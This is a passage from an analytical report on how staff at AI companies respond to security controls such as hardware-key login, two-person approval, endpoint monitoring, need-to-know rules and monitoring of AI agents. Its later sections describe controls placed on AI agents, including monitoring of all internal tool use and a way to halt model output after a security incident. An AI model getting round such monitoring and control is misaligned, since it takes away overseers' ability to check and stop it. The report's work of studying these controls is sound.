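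The prediction about login is the safest because many university records support it and it depends least on what the system protects. Hardware keys also avoid some common failures, such as a push notification that never arrives. A company could still undo the benefit by ending sessions too often, as UC Berkeley did. Anthropic enforces session timeouts but has not published how long its sessions last.

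Two-person approval could take far more time than login. If a researcher makes three requests a day and waits ten minutes for each, the waits total 115 hours over 230 working days. With a one-minute wait, the total falls to 11.5 hours, about what a heavy Duo user might spend on 20 prompts a day. A security team should therefore measure the wait and the number of requests before asking whether staff support the rule. It should also check a sample of approvals, because the records would show perfect compliance even if colleagues approved every request without reading the reason.

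The evidence on monitoring software is harder to apply because it concerns EDR, which looks for signs of malicious software, whereas insider-risk monitoring looks for signs that an employee is about to steal or leak something. University of California faculty opposed EDR partly because they feared it could be used to watch them, especially during a political dispute with the federal government.

AI companies have their own political disputes. More than 1,000 employees at AI companies signed a petition about slowing AI development, and researchers have criticized their employers in public. If a company used security logs to identify who organized such a petition, staff might come to distrust even ordinary malware detection. Published limits on access to the logs, like Cambridge's, would reassure employees more than a promise to use the data only for security.

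The effect of limits on outgoing traffic will be easy to misjudge from complaints, because people with slow transfers often don't complain. A new employee might assume that a large dataset always takes a day to reach another site. Timing the transfers would reveal delays better than waiting for complaints, and would help the company raise the limit for a particular job instead of exempting a whole team.

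OpenAI's rule cuts the model off from the live internet during training, and its announcement was not about employees' own browsing. The rule still makes some research harder. A team that trains a model to search the web would have to use saved pages or a simulated web, and might learn too late that the model handles real sites badly. A large internal collection of pages could reduce the problem, much as internal software collections help researchers in secure environments.

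Output checking is the least likely of the six to survive unchanged, because it takes so much work. Suppose 500 researchers each produce four results a day, and two people check each result, as is usual in British secure environments, spending ten minutes each. The company would need about 83 full-time checkers. Even a rich company would probably prefer to automate this, as Anthropic has partly done with code review. Automation would shorten the wait, but someone would still have to review the cases the software flags, and researchers with unusual results would wait longest.

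These predictions assume that the companies enforce the rules evenly. If senior researchers receive exceptions that junior ones do not, staff could dislike a control because it is unfair, even if it takes little time. Counts of exceptions by team and rank would reveal uneven enforcement, and the companies almost certainly have them.

### Need-to-know limits

Under a need-to-know rule, employees can see only the information their jobs require. There is little academic evidence on such rules. With blinded analysis and embargoes, scientists decide for themselves what to hide and for how long. Secure environments separate projects, mainly to protect patients or other people whose data they hold. These practices don't show how researchers respond when an employer stops them from reading another team's work.

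Evidence from the companies is mixed. OpenAI used tenting on its o1 model and has long had a reputation for secrecy. Gizmodo (2025), describing an account by the former OpenAI engineer Calvin French-Owen, wrote that the company's culture "makes Apple look like an open book." Yet staff with access to the main code repository could read the details of many projects. A researcher could therefore be excluded from one project but see others in full, and some employees thought that colleagues could see too much.

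Reuters also reported that relatively open research practices help AI companies recruit people and encourage creative work, according to EconoTimes. The benefit is plausible but hard to measure, because researchers never learn what a closed project could have taught them. Two teams might run the same failed experiment a month apart without knowing it. Surveys and counts of complaints would miss this waste, but a company could estimate it by having someone with full access look for duplicated work.

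French-Owen wrote that OpenAI "started like Los Alamos" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He was referring to scientists and tinkerers at the edge of their field, but the comparison is also useful for thinking about security.

Scientists at America's nuclear weapons laboratories have worked under need-to-know rules since the Second World War. In June 1999, after suspicions of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos, a panel led by former senator Warren Rudman published *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst*. It praised the laboratories' research but blamed years of security failures on the Energy Department's bureaucracy and on a culture that resisted reform. The department then planned polygraph (lie detector) tests for thousands of employees. Many scientists objected that the tests were unreliable and would drive talented people away, and in 2002 a National Research Council committee agreed that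 polygraphs were too inaccurate for screening employees. The department later cut back its testing. These scientists already held security clearances and worked in closed buildings, so they evidently objected to a test that had weak evidence behind it and put their honesty in doubt, rather than to secrecy itself. AI researchers may likewise accept locked projects more readily than intrusive checks on their loyalty. But weapons scientists had chosen classified careers, and few could take the same work to a rival company, so the precedent probably overstates how much secrecy AI researchers will tolerate.

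AI tools also strengthen the case for need-to-know rules. Reuters noted that the size and complexity of OpenAI's main code repository may once have discouraged anyone from searching it for secrets, but that AI agents can now sift through that much material. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. An employee with broad access and a capable agent could learn in an afternoon what used to take months of reading. Companies may therefore restrict access further even if staff are as trustworthy as before.

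### Whether controls now fall more on agents than on people

Most of the new controls OpenAI announced after July 2026 apply to AI systems. The company removed live internet access during training and gave staff a way to stop a model's output quickly. It now monitors every internal use of its models that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Rep. Lieu's office reproduced an earlier statement in which OpenAI said it monitors all uses of its Astra model as an agent for risky actions, including during training and testing.

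This suggests that the strictest controls at OpenAI now apply more to agents than to people. That inference may be wrong, because it relies on what the company has chosen to announce. OpenAI had just had a public incident involving its models, so it had good reason to publicize its controls on them. Companies have less reason to publicize how they watch their staff. Controls on people are growing too, as shown by the office turnstiles, the vetting and the hiring from intelligence agencies. Anthropic's two-person approval, for example, applies to employees. A fair comparison would need counts of how many actions each company blocks or delays, separately for people and agents.

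If the inference is right, some of the academic objections are weaker when the controls apply to agents. An agent has no private email on its computer, and it does not lose its train of thought while waiting for a login prompt. Staff also seem to want agents under control, judging by the two OpenAI employees who warned about weak monitoring during tests. Researchers should therefore object less to a rule that confines an agent to a closed system than to one that confines them.

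Controls applied to jobs rather than to researchers may still affect the researchers. When OpenAI reviewed research jobs one by one before letting them resume, the people who had planned the experiments had to wait. Scientists had the same experience when new login rules at supercomputing centers stopped their unattended programs. Karlsruhe's remedy, a key limited to one approved command, would not suit agents, which are useful largely because nobody has to specify each command in advance.

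Complaints at AI companies will probably shift from login prompts to blocked agents and slow reviews of what agents may do. This is a low-confidence prediction because no academic study has covered anything similar. It will have been wrong if, a year from now, most requests for help and exceptions are still about employees' own access.

Monitoring what AI agents do could also revive the privacy dispute. A record of everything an agent does for a researcher includes the researcher's instructions, half-formed ideas and mistakes. If the researcher uses the agent all day, the company gets a fuller account of that person's work than EDR on a laptop would provide. Staff who welcomed the monitoring as a check on AI may object if a manager quotes those records in a performance review.
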